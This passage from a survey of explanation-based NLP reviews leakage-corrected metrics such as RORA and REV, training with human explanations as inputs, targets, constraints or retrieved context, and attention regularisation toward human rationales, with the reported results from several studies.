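Jiang and colleagues go back to using the question as the baseline, and try to train a model in three stages so that it can't benefit from leaked answers.

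To find words that leak the answer, the researchers train a very simple classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone. They deliberately keep it weak so that it will pick up shortcuts like "true" and "false" but not follow an argument. They then use integrated gradients to score how much each word contributes to the classifier's predictions, average each word's score over the whole dataset, and count words above a threshold as leaking.

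A T5 model blanks out the words that leak the answer and fills the gaps once for each possible answer. For example, "The answer is true" stays the same in one version and becomes "The answer is false" in the other, while the correct label remains true in both. The model usually restores words that have little connection to the answer, so marking too many words as leaks does limited harm.

**Training the evaluator.** A larger model learns to predict the correct label from the question and every version of the explanation. "True" and "false" no longer indicate the label, because each now appears with both labels. Training also includes a penalty, known as invariant risk minimisation, that discourages the evaluator from relying on anything whose connection with the label differs between versions:

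training loss = sum over versions of (prediction error + λ × invariance penalty)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A separate model learns to predict the answer from the question alone. At test time, the evaluator reads the original, unedited explanation:

RORA = average of [ln p(answer | question, explanation) − ln p(answer | question)]

Deleting or masking the leaking words would not work as well. English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, so a gap after "could" suggests that the missing word was "not" and the answer is false. Poché and colleagues similarly note that synonyms and descriptions can still reveal class names hidden in explanations.

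#### The StrategyQA test

Jiang and colleagues compared the human facts with three artificial explanations: the facts with the answer attached, a restatement, and the bare answer. A good metric should score the facts about the same with or without the answer, and score both versions well above the other two explanations.

| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
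| Human facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| Bare answer | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA passes. Its score of 0.115 means that the facts raised the probability of the correct answer by about 12% on average, and attaching the answer made almost no difference. Under REV, the human facts did not raise that probability above the vacuous baseline. The bare answer got REV's highest score, probably because the baseline left the probability slightly below 1 and "The answer is true" raised it the rest of the way.

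The result clearly depends on the correction. Without the three stages, the same information measure gave the facts 0.121 and the bare answer 0.673. But some leakage remains even with RORA, since the bare answer should score zero and doesn't. The settings also matter. With a less sensitive threshold for leaking words, restatements scored noticeably higher, and when λ exceeded 100, the evaluator ignored so much that all scores fell towards zero. These artificial leaks are also easy to find, because they contain the same few words every time.

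RORA scored ECQA's human explanations at 1.30, restatements at 0.325 and bare answers at 0.025. The high score is weak evidence that ECQA's explanations consist mostly of reasons. In earlier tests, they probably improved accuracy so much because they gave away the answer. One explanation says that Rio de Janeiro is known for disco, that New York is not, and that a hotel "is not the town known for disco". Most of this restates the answer or rules out the alternatives without giving a reason. The words that give away the answer also change from one question to the next, so a detector that averages over the dataset may overlook them. CoS-E's human explanations scored 0.398, only slightly above the restatements.

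#### Why GPT-4 outscored the human facts

Jiang and colleagues also gave four language models the StrategyQA questions with their answers and asked them for explanations. GPT-4's explanations scored 0.283 and GPT-3.5's scored 0.253, both more than twice the human facts' score of 0.115. Llama 2 7B's scored 0.100 and Flan-T5 Large's scored 0.061.

The most likely reason is that the human "explanations" were never written as explanations. Jiang and colleagues joined together the facts that StrategyQA provides for each question, which leaves the reader to combine them, while GPT-4 could include the steps that connect the facts. Their results with DeBERTa, a stronger evaluator that could presumably do more of the combining itself, support this. When it replaced T5, the human facts scored 0.381 and GPT-4's explanations 0.474. GPT-4's score was then only about a quarter higher than the human facts'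 score, down from about two and a half times as high with T5.

Leakage may account for some of the 0.168 gap, but not all of it, because the bare answer scores only 0.038 on RORA. Without RORA's correction, GPT-4's explanations scored 0.501, so they evidently revealed many answers, while the score for the human facts hardly changed. One explanation listed under GPT-4 ends with "The answer: yes", but the same text also appears under Flan-T5, so one entry is presumably a mistake.

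Crowdworkers rated the four models' explanations in the same order as RORA, with averages from 2.69 for GPT-4 down to 0.39 for Flan-T5 on a scale from −1 to 3. They didn't rate the human facts, so their ratings don't show whether people also prefer GPT-4's explanations to those facts.

### What the scores assume about the evaluator

Information is defined relative to a set of models V, so no explanation has a single correct score. Switching from T5 to DeBERTa more than tripled the score of the same human facts. Chen and colleagues likewise found that REV varied with the type of model. These metrics can compare explanations under the same evaluator, but their absolute values mean little.

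A stronger evaluator can make the metrics less useful. If it already knows the answer, H(answer | question) is close to zero, and even an excellent explanation can add almost no information. Current language models can probably answer many of the questions in these datasets unaided, so they would make poor evaluators for them. In the extreme case, an ideal reasoner who knew all the relevant facts would learn nothing from a valid argument, since it could already have worked the argument out. The metrics therefore need an evaluator that can follow the explanation but can't answer the question without it.

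Chen and colleagues warn that REV's evaluator needs to be trained on good human explanations, because a model trained on poor ones may not learn how to use good ones. RORA assumes that anything a very simple classifier can use to predict the answer is a shortcut, which can be wrong. If a genuine reason often involves the same word, such as "extinct" in questions about whether an animal could do something today, RORA may edit that reason out along with the leaks.

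Neither REV nor RORA checks whether an explanation is true, so a false but convincing explanation can score as well as a correct one. Jiang and colleagues told their crowdworkers to ignore what they knew about the facts, so the human ratings are suitable for checking RORA but not for judging the explanations as a whole.

It is also unclear how well these scores predict what helps people. For individual StrategyQA explanations, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36 and REV's was 0.05. REV had matched people's ranking of four sources of ECQA explanations, but ranking four averages is much easier than judging single explanations. In the study by Hase and colleagues, people were better at predicting people's answers from explanations, and models were better at predicting models' answers, by about 13 points on average.

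### Finding where the answer appears

Language models now often write long reasoning before they answer, and newer studies measure how its usefulness changes along the way. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) applies the information formula to each step:

information in step k = H(answer | question, first k − 1 steps) − H(answer | question, first k steps)

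Scoring each step doesn't correct for leakage, because a step that just states the answer can still receive a large score. But the scores show whether the uncertainty fell gradually or only when the answer appeared.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested this by giving one model's reasoning to weaker models in growing portions, from nothing to the full text. The weaker models either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, 94.5% of the models' first correct answers came only once the text contained the answer when they had to answer immediately. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. The same text can therefore help a model solve the problem or only give it an answer to copy, depending on whether the model can keep reasoning.

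Results on other tasks were less clear. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, 64.4% of first correct immediate answers came before the text gave the answer, partly because the weaker models had already learned some of the material. On ZebraLogic, whose puzzles have answers with many parts, the figure was 40.1%. But by the time the models first answered correctly, the text had given 82.8% of the parts on average, so a check for the complete answer would have missed most of the leakage.

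Cutting the text off before the answer is simpler than RORA's editing and needs no specially trained evaluator. It suits reasoning that builds towards a conclusion, but not a short human explanation that mentions the answer in its first few words.

Text written by someone who already knows the answer may be more likely to mention it early. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on reasoning that another model wrote with the answer in view to models trained on reasoning written without it. On new mathematics problems, the first group stated the correct answer in the first fifth of their reasoning in 48.7% and 45.2% of cases, compared with 36.5% and 35.8% for the second. The first group also wrote more and scored worse. The annotators of e-SNLI and CoS-E knew the answer too, although people may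 not respond to that knowledge as models do.

Tests on altered questions also limit the effect of leakage. In a study of GPT-4, Hong and Roth found that explanations made observers less likely to repeat the model's original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. Merely restating the answer would, if anything, have encouraged observers to repeat it, so the explanations must have contributed something else.

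## Using explanations as inputs, targets or constraints in training

A classifier that learns only from labels must infer which of the hundreds of words in a review justified each label. Zaidan and colleagues narrowed this search with rationales, which are passages that annotators marked as justifying the label. For each marked passage, they made a contrast example, a copy of the review without that passage. If the annotator marked "superb and moving" in "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving", the contrast example is "The plot drags but the acting is". A good classifier should be less confident that this copy is positive, because some of the evidence is missing.

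Their classifier was a support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A total above zero means positive. Ordinary training looks for small weights that give each positive review a score of at least 1 and each negative review a score of −1 or less. Zaidan and colleagues added a second requirement for positive reviews, and its mirror image for negative ones:

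score(review) − score(contrast example) ≥ µ

The left side is the combined weight of the deleted words, apart from any that also occur elsewhere in the review. If "superb" has a weight of 0.5, "moving" 0.3 and "and" 0, the left side is 0.8. If µ is 1, training penalises the shortfall of 0.2. The requirement does not constrain unmarked words, so "drags" can keep its negative weight.

With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Using the marks on only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. Marking a review takes about twice as long as only labeling it, so 800 marked reviews (89.3%) take about as long to annotate as 1,600 unmarked ones (88.5%). That difference is small for a test set of 200 reviews, and Zaidan and colleagues don't claim to have shown that marking is a significantly better use of time than labeling more reviews.

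The marks were useful even though they were a poor substitute for the reviews. An ordinary classifier trained on the marked passages alone did worse than one trained on reviews with those passages removed. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that rationales produced by a program helped just as much as those marked by a person.

### Three roles for an explanation

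Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, organise the many ways of training with explanations around a standard formula. Training looks for the parameters, or internal weights, that are most probable given the texts and labels:

p(parameters | texts, labels) ∝ p(labels | texts, parameters) × p(parameters)

An explanation can be an extra input that the model reads along with the text, or a target that it has to predict along with the label. It can also change the prior, which determines how acceptable each set of parameters is before the labels are taken into account. Zaidan's contrast examples are a prior because they favour classifiers that give weight to the marked words.

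The same explanation can often fill more than one role. Zaidan and colleagues found they could impose the constraint without special software by subtracting each contrast example from its review, dividing the result by µ, and adding it to the training data as another labelled example. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) treated the marks as data to predict, modelling how an annotator who knows the right parameters would choose what to highlight.

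#### Constraints: labelling more text with parsed rules

Written explanations can also act as a prior if a program turns them into rules. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, did this for tasks such as deciding whether a sentence says that two people are married. One annotator wrote, "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." Their system used such explanations in four steps:

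1. A parser with 200 hand-written templates turns each explanation into every rule it could mean.
2. Filters remove rules that give the wrong label to the sentence they came from, label every sentence the same way, or duplicate another rule.
3. The remaining rules label thousands of new sentences. A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it conflicts with the others, and combines their votes.
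4. An ordinary classifier trains on the resulting labels.

For the marriage task, 30 explanations produced 156 candidate rules, but only 10% were correct readings of the explanations. The filters left 19 rules, 84% of which were correct. The table compares the F1 scores (in percent) of the final classifiers with those of classifiers trained on 60 ordinary labels, which took about as long to collect as 30 explanations.

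| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Proteins and the enzymes that act on them | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

Classifiers trained on enough ordinary labels outperformed those trained on explanations in all three tasks. The time comparison also favors explanations in the disease task, because someone produced them by translating into English the rules that experts had already programmed.

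Replacing the parser with hand-made correct readings of the explanations raised the average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8. An explanation can be true of its own sentence and still be a poor rule for others. In 57% of cases, Hancock and colleagues could make a correctly read rule more accurate by changing one element. For example, one annotator justified a label by pointing out that "husband" came right before the first person's name. As a general rule this was right 13.6% of the time, but the same rule about the second person was right 66.2% of the time. The final classifier also learned patterns that no annotator had mentioned, such as "could produce a" between a chemical and a disease.

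Later work, such as *Teach me how to Label* (2021), uses language models instead of a hand-written grammar to write the rules.

#### Targets: predicting the explanation as well

When the explanation is a target, the model learns to produce both the label and the explanation, and training minimises a combined error:

total = label error + λ × explanation error

The constant λ sets how much the explanations count. The two tasks share most of the model's parameters, so learning to write "the praise for the performances outweighs that" might also improve how the model weighs praise against complaints. The model needs explanations only during training, so nobody has to write them for new texts.

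Training models to write free-text explanations as well as answers has worked poorly. Hase and Bansal cite four studies, none of which improved accuracy. They find it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its answers. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) found that classification improved when language models learned to write explanations with their labels. But replacing the explanations with random words also improved it, perhaps because the extra text kept the models from fitting the labels too closely. A gain from this kind of training is therefore not evidence that the model learned from the reasons in the explanations.

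#### Inputs: reading the explanation with the text

For *ExpBERT*, Murty, Koh and Liang (2020) wrote 40 general statements about married couples, such as "{person 1} and {person 2} went on a honeymoon". Their system fills in the two names and pairs each statement with the sentence to be classified. The language model BERT, already trained on natural language inference, turns each pair into 768 numbers that reflect whether the sentence implies the statement. A small classifier then predicts the relation from all these numbers. Each statement took about a minute to write. With the statements, the system needed about 2,000 labelled examples to match its performance with 22,000 examples and no statements.

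Murty and colleagues kept BERT frozen, so only the small classifier could learn from the labels. Cui and Chen repeated the comparison with BERT fine-tuned as well in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023). The table gives F1 without and with explanations. TACRED is a dataset of sentences, each labelled with one of 41 kinds of relation or with none.

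| Dataset | BERT frozen (Murty and colleagues) | BERT fine-tuned (Cui and Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 52.9 → 63.5 | 75.5 → 76.0 |
| Chemicals and diseases | 49.7 → 52.4 | 57.8 → 56.9 |
| TACRED | 64.7 → 67.9 | 66.8 → 67.0 |

The explanations helped a model that could not adapt to the task but made little difference to one that could. The savings in labelled data also disappeared.

The two groups disagree about why the explanations helped the frozen model. When Murty and colleagues replaced the explanations' words with random ones, F1 fell to 56.4 for married couples and 49.6 for diseases, so the meaning seemed to matter. Cui and Chen instead added four meaningless tokens and let training adjust their numerical representations. This gave F1 scores of 64.7 and 53.5, slightly better than the human explanations. They conclude that explanations mainly give the model extra room to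 adapt. Their result shows that training on thousands of labels can replace what the explanations provide. It doesn't show that the explanations' meaning had no effect, since untrained random words did worse on married couples in both studies.

### The cost of needing explanations at test time

The most direct way to use explanations as inputs is to give the model a separate human explanation with every text. This defeats the purpose of automation, because someone would have to read and explain each new text and could label it instead. The explanation may also give away the answer, as ECQA's probably do, in which case the apparent improvement in the model comes from the person who wrote the explanation.

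People write Murty's single set of statements only once, which avoids the cost. But the model has to process every text with every statement, which made training 20 to 32 times slower in Cui and Chen's tests and would be impractical with thousands of explanations. Another option is a model that writes or selects its own explanation and then predicts from it. According to Hase and Bansal, models that write explanations first had not produced lasting gains in accuracy.

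They preferred retrieval. For each new text, a retriever searches the explanations collected for the training data and gives the most relevant ones to the classifier:

p(label | text) = sum over retrieved explanations of p(explanation | text) × p(label | text, explanation)

If the retriever gives two explanations weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.4 with the second, the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Training adjusts both the classifier and the weights the retriever assigns. During training, the retriever can't use a text's own explanation, because new texts won't have one.

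### A task built to need explanations

To find out when retrieval works, Hase and Bansal designed a synthetic task that let them control what the explanations contained. Each item is a sequence of 20 integers. One sequence starts with 962 and 1, and its other 18 numbers include two 80s, one 40, two 27s and seven 17s.

The first number, the index, determines two pairs of integers. For 962 they are (80, 40) and (17, 27). The second number selects the first pair if it is 1 and the second pair if it is 2. The label is 1 if the selected pair's first integer appears more often in the sequence than its second. This sequence has more 80s than 40s, so its label is 1. The explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27).

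The training set had 5,000 sequences, ten for each of 500 index values. The pairs were random, so 80 or 40 can't be inferred from the number 962. In half of the sequences, the irrelevant pair pointed to the wrong label. The test set had 50,000 new sequences with the same 500 index values.

Trained on 5,000 sequences without explanations, RoBERTa reached only 62.2% accuracy. It had to discover 1,000 different comparisons, two for each index value, from about five examples of each. Ten times as much training data raised accuracy to 87.1%. With the original 5,000 sequences and retrieved explanations, accuracy was above 98%. The model could then use all 5,000 examples to learn a single procedure, which was to find an explanation with the same index, read off the selected pair and compare the counts.

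Explanations were unnecessary when there were few comparisons to learn. With two index values and 2,500 sequences for each, RoBERTa did as well without explanations as with the right ones.

The task is very favourable to retrieval because every training sequence shares its exact explanation with nine others. The retriever may not use a sequence's own explanation, but it can use an identical one. In a harder version, each index value occurred only once and the test set used new values, so no retrieved explanation could be exactly right. Retrieval then improved accuracy by 7.6 points if similar index values had similar pairs, and by 4.3 points if they did not. In the original task, removing the index from the sequences reduced accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%, because the retriever could no longer match explanations to sequences.

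### Why retrieval didn't help on real data

Hase and Bansal then tried retrieval on e-SNLI, TACRED and SemEval, a dataset of relations between nouns. The table gives accuracy with the full training sets.

| Dataset | Training texts | Explanations | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 549,367 | 91.06% | 91.41% |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 203 | 76.94% | 76.91% |
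| TACRED | 68,124 | 169 | 88.29% | 88.59% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and smaller training sets gave the same result. The margins of error were 0.7 to 2.2 points, so a small benefit is possible. By comparison, increasing TACRED's training data from 5,000 to 10,000 texts without explanations raised accuracy by a statistically significant 1.28 points.

Hase and Bansal derive six conditions for retrieval to help from their experiments with integers. They conclude that these datasets fail at least one condition, but they don't determine which. An e-SNLI example shows where the problem probably lies. The premise says that a baby decides a guitar seems fun to play with, the hypothesis is "A blonde baby", and the label is neutral. The retriever may not use the explanation written for this pair, "Not all babies are blonde", but it could find "Not all girls have blonde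 hair", which an annotator wrote about a different pair.

| Condition | In the example | Does it depend on the model's ability? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation helps the model infer something relevant that it can't infer as well from the text alone | Probably not, because RoBERTa has read enough to know that hair colour varies | Yes, and more knowledge makes it harder to meet |
| An easily computed feature links explanations to new texts | Yes, both mention being blonde | Partly, since the retriever has to recognise the link |
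| Explanations are relevant to other texts | Only sometimes | Mostly on the data |
| The classifier can interpret the explanation, or learn to | Probably, though perhaps only as a hint that the label is neutral | Yes |
| The classifier is good enough before the retriever starts training | Yes, it reaches 84.8% with 5,000 pairs and no explanations | Yes |
| The retriever is good enough before the classifier starts training | Probably, since it had already learned to compare sentences | Yes |

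The same explanation can mislead the classifier on a similar pair. Hartmann and Sonntag quote a pair whose premise describes a blond child kneeling on a couch and whose hypothesis gives the child brown hair. The correct label is contradiction, but the explanation "Not all girls have blonde hair" suggests neutral. The model has to compare the two hair colours to rule the explanation out, and that comparison makes the explanation unnecessary.

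In TACRED, the explanation for "SUBJ's husband OBJ died in 1995" is that "'s husband" occurs between the two names and at most five words separate them. All of that is visible in the sentence, so a model with 68,124 labelled examples has little need of the explanation. Hancock and colleagues got large gains from very similar explanations, but their classifier had no other labels to learn from. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on both its content and what else the model has learned.

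### Whether a person can tell a model anything new

In a shorter version of the paper, also called *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2022) give three possible reasons why explanations often fail to help. Researchers may not have found the right method, the model may already know what the explanation says, or it may learn everything it needs from the texts and labels. Either of the last two would mean that people have nothing useful to explain for some tasks.

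Because a retriever chooses explanations using only the text, a model could in principle learn to infer the information they provide directly from the text, without explanations. In the task with integers, it could memorise which pairs belong to index 962. Hase and Bansal accept that this is equally true of real tasks.

But learning from labels alone, even where it is possible in principle, can take far more examples. RoBERTa had not learned all the pairs even from 50,000 sequences without explanations, while 5,000 with explanations were enough. The argument also holds only if the labels cover every case the explanations would. If a company sorts complaints by an unpublished list of faults, and a rare fault never occurs in the labelled examples, training on those examples will not reveal how to treat it, but one sentence from an employee could.

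The claim that the model has already learned the content is more convincing for datasets like e-SNLI, whose explanations mostly state common knowledge. But a model may not use what it has learned. The classifier that relies on "but the", for example, may also have learned that "superb" is praise. An explanation could still help by showing which of two patterns to follow when both fit the training data.

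Hase and Bansal tested this possibility by making the relevant and irrelevant pairs of integers always point to the same label during training. Even with a perfect retriever, accuracy on test data where the pairs could disagree was only about 75%, which is what a model would get by answering 1 whenever either comparison favoured 1. Explanations that listed only the relevant pair did no better, even when the irrelevant pair was uninformative during training. A person would understand that the two listed numbers were the ones to count, but RoBERTa processed them like any other numbers in the sequence.

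This is a serious problem for explanations as inputs, because the model has to learn what they mean from the same data that doesn't distinguish the two patterns. It is less serious for constraints. Zaidan and colleagues decided in advance that a mark means "these words should carry weight" and built that interpretation into training, so their classifier didn't have to learn it. Hase and Bansal's experiments therefore don't rule out using human marks to correct a spurious correlation, even if the model has already learned what every marked word means.

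A model that knows more has less to gain from a retrieved explanation, but it is also better at interpreting one. Evidence so far supports both effects. Fine-tuning BERT removed most of the benefit of Murty's statements, and an earlier retrieval method that had improved results with BERT gave no gain when Hase and Bansal tested it with RoBERTa. But Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* that only large models benefited from explanations in their prompts.

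RoBERTa dates from 2019, so its failure to interpret a two-number explanation is weak evidence about current models, which can follow a written instruction to count 80s and 40s. Its lack of improvement on e-SNLI probably applies to current models too, because they have learned even more about babies and hair colour. Explanations are more likely to help current models when they contain facts or rules missing from the training data, such as the company's list of faults.

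## Training models to attend to the words humans marked

Attention regularisation penalises a model during training for attending to words that humans did not mark. It is a constraint, like the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues. Researchers still use it. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, for example, uses it to detect hate speech. Most studies report that it improves classifiers a little, but two recent ones give reasons to doubt that the marked words cause the improvement.

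### From marks to a training penalty

The method has four steps:

1. **Extract the attention.** BERT puts a special classification token in front of each text and predicts the label from that token's final representation. The researcher takes the attention weights from this token to every word, usually in the last layer. Each layer of BERT has 12 attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights, so the researcher averages them or picks a few.
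2. **Turn the marks into target weights.** The simplest way is to divide a total of 1 equally among the marked words and give the others 0.
3. **Choose a loss.** This is a formula for how far the attention is from the target.
4. **Add it to the label error**, with a weight λ that sets how much the attention counts:

total = label error + λ × attention error

Suppose the classifier that relies on "but the" distributes its attention over the film review like this:

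| | The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb | and | moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the model gives the review a 0.70 probability of being positive, the label error is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. The squared differences between attention and target add up to 0.21, so with λ = 1 the total is 0.57. Training can lower this total by raising the positive probability or by moving attention from "but" and "the" to the marked words. Training also moves attention away from "drags", whereas Zaidan's constraint did not apply to unmarked words.

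Other losses treat the same attention differently. The table gives sums over the ten words, though some papers use averages.

| Loss | What it adds up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (attention − target)² for every word | 0.21 |
| Absolute error | the size of the difference for every word | 1.30 |
| KL divergence | target × ln(target ÷ attention) for marked words | 1.16 |
| Attention mass | attention on unmarked words | 0.65 |
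| Order loss | (attention ÷ highest unmarked attention − 1)² for marked words below that highest value | 1.44 |

The order loss is the least strict. It falls to zero once every marked word gets at least as much attention as every unmarked one, so "drags" could keep a fair share of the attention. But it would still increase attention to the uninformative "and".

The target can also give unmarked words a small weight. Mathew and colleagues did this by averaging the marks of two or three annotators and applying the softmax function, with an adjustable "temperature" that controls how small the weight is. Muscato and colleagues extend their objection about hidden disagreement to such training, because it still assumes one correct label per text.

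Without a temperature setting, softmax produces very weak targets for long texts. In the ten-word review, the four marked words would get 64% of the attention. One set of film reviews discussed below averages 489 tokens per review, with 33 marked. In a review of that size, the marked tokens would get only 16% of the attention, compared with 7% if attention were spread evenly.

Values of λ can't be compared directly between losses, because the losses have very different scales. For an untrained BERT on those film reviews, the average attention mass was 0.99 and the mean squared error was 0.0000008. With the same λ, the first penalty would be over a million times larger than the second.

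### Gains on inference, hate speech and reviews

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. They guided its attention with the average of two targets, one built from the highlighted words and the other from words in the sentence pair that also appear in the free-text explanation, excluding common words such as "the". Supervising three of the 12 attention heads in the last layer worked better than supervising all 12, perhaps because different heads have different functions.

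The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 training runs.

| Test set | What it contains | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Pairs like the training data | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard | SNLI pairs that a model misjudges if it reads only the hypothesis | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MNLI (matched part) | Pairs from another dataset | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| HANS | Pairs on which simple rules about sentence structure fail | 56.83 | 58.42 |
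| ANLI | Pairs designed to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains are small but, given the number of runs, unlikely to be due to chance. Every change was statistically significant except the fall on ANLI. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, accuracy on SNLI rose by only 0.1 points, to 92.69%.

Part of the gain may be explained by a well-known flaw in SNLI: the hypotheses often reveal the label by themselves, so a model can do well while largely ignoring the premise. Regularising all 12 heads raised the share of the classification token's attention that went to the premise and the separator after it from 23% to 51%. This fits the larger gain on SNLI-hard, where reading only the hypothesis fails.

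On hate speech, Mathew and colleagues used λ = 100, and BERT's accuracy rose slightly, from 0.690 to 0.698. The effect on bias was larger. They measured bias by how well the model separated toxic posts that mention a group, such as women or Muslims, from normal posts that mention the same group. Combined over ten groups, this score rose from 0.762 to 0.807.

The explanations did not improve in the same way. Although BERT was trained to match its attention to the human marks, its agreement with them fell from 0.778 to 0.626 AUPRC. ERASER sufficiency, for which lower is better, worsened from 0.057 to 0.160. The same training raised agreement in an older kind of neural network from 0.643 to 0.841. A gain in accuracy or fairness is therefore not evidence that the model's attention has moved closer to the human marks.

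In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested models on out-of-domain texts, which earlier studies had mostly neglected. They trained BigBird, a model that can read long texts, on sentences from film reviews (SST), then tested it on reviews from other sources. They compared six losses, regularising either attention or other measures of word importance. The table shows accuracy when attention was regularised with absolute error, the loss that did best overall on sentiment.

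| Test set | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| Amazon product reviews | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| Yelp business reviews | 92.1% | 94.8% |
| Movies (full film reviews) | 89.8% | 96.2% |

No version improved significantly on data like the training data, but many did on the other sources. Joshi and colleagues also tested on pairs of film reviews, each made up of an original and a copy edited to change its meaning. The share of pairs in which the model judged both reviews correctly rose from 73.9% to 81.3%. They report that an hour spent marking words improved out-of-domain performance more than an hour spent labelling more texts.

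These results come from three training runs per method, and the runs varied a lot. When models were trained without the marks, accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. When the researchers regularised a separate extractor like the one in UNIREX, accuracy on Movies ranged from 74.7% to 94.5%, depending on the loss.

Marking individual texts may not be necessary for sentiment. Joshi and colleagues replaced the human marks with general lists of words that express feelings, and treated every listed word in a text as marked. With attention and absolute error, accuracy was 94.7% on Yelp and 94.3% on Movies, close to the results with human marks. The general hint that emotional words matter may have been what helped.

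### Whether the model relies on the marked words

Regularised models are usually thought to make these gains because they base their predictions on better evidence. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this directly in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, using the same model, training data and loss as Joshi and colleagues, but with 15 training runs.

The benefit shrank with more runs. Regularising attention raised average F1 by 2.1 points on Movies, a third of the accuracy gain that Joshi and colleagues had found, and by 0.2 to 0.7 points on three other sources. Much of this improvement arose because regularised training was less likely than ordinary training to produce a classifier that did badly on unfamiliar reviews.

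Training had pushed last-layer attention towards the marked words, so Ferreira and colleagues could not use it alone to find out what the models relied on. They also measured word importance with methods that training had not targeted. Last-layer attention is a local method because it describes a single layer, while global methods follow information through the whole network. One global method, attention rollout, combines the attention weights of all the layers. Two others, ALTI and DecompX, also account for the other calculations in each layer.

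The difference matters because, by the last layer, the representation of "superb" already contains information from other words. A classifier can therefore attend to "superb" in the last layer, which looks sensible, while still basing its prediction on "but the", as it did before.

The researchers also varied how strictly they enforced the target. Ordinary regularisation adds the two errors together, so a model can accept a large attention error if that helps it predict the labels. In the strict version, training had to keep the attention error below a limit:

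minimise label error, subject to attention error ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest attention error a model reached when trained only to reduce that error. The next table shows agreement with the SST rationales as the area under the ROC curve, where random rankings score 0.5. The last column shows F1 on Movies, in percent.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
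| No regularisation | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 91.0 |
| Attention, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 93.1 |
| Attention, strict | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 90.6 |
| Rollout, ordinary | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 92.7 |
| Rollout, strict | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 89.6 |

Regularising last-layer attention more than doubled its agreement with the words humans marked, but changed ALTI only slightly and left rollout and DecompX unchanged. When the researchers examined each layer separately, they found a change only in the top one. Even the strict version of the regularisation had little effect on the rest of the network.

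Ordinary regularisation of rollout failed for a different reason. The model hardly reduced the attention error, presumably because doing so would have made the labels harder to predict. Only the strict versions of global methods changed every measure of importance, but the resulting models were worse classifiers. With strict rollout, F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST and by between 1.5 and 2.5 points on the other sources. A strict version that used a gradient-based measure of word importance scored only 75.8 on Movies and was hard to train.

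The models that generalised better did not clearly rely more on the marked words. Others relied more on them but generalised worse. Agreement with the marks also did not predict which individual training runs would do well on new sources.

This is good evidence against the usual account of the gains, but weaker evidence that relying on human reasons is harmful. Carton and colleagues derived the SST rationales by a rule from sentiment labels for the phrases within each sentence, so nobody highlighted them as reasons for a label. RoBERTa lost accuracy when it saw only these rationales, so we should expect a model forced to rely on them to lose accuracy too. The same experiment might turn out differently with more complete rationales, and Ferreira and colleagues studied only sentiment and one model.

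### Marking random words instead

If regularised models do not use the marked words, the penalty might help no matter which words it favours. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* by regularising attention towards random tokens as a control. For each training text, they picked as many tokens as the annotator had marked, choosing only unmarked ones wherever possible.

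They trained BERT and DeBERTa on four datasets: the film reviews that Zaidan's team annotated, SST, HateXplain, and VAST, which contains online comments for or against a topic. They tested the five losses described above with 100, 200, 500 or all of the training texts, and averaged the results over three runs. They also tried a penalty intended to spread attention evenly over the text. Before choosing λ, they rescaled each loss so that it started at the same size as the label error.

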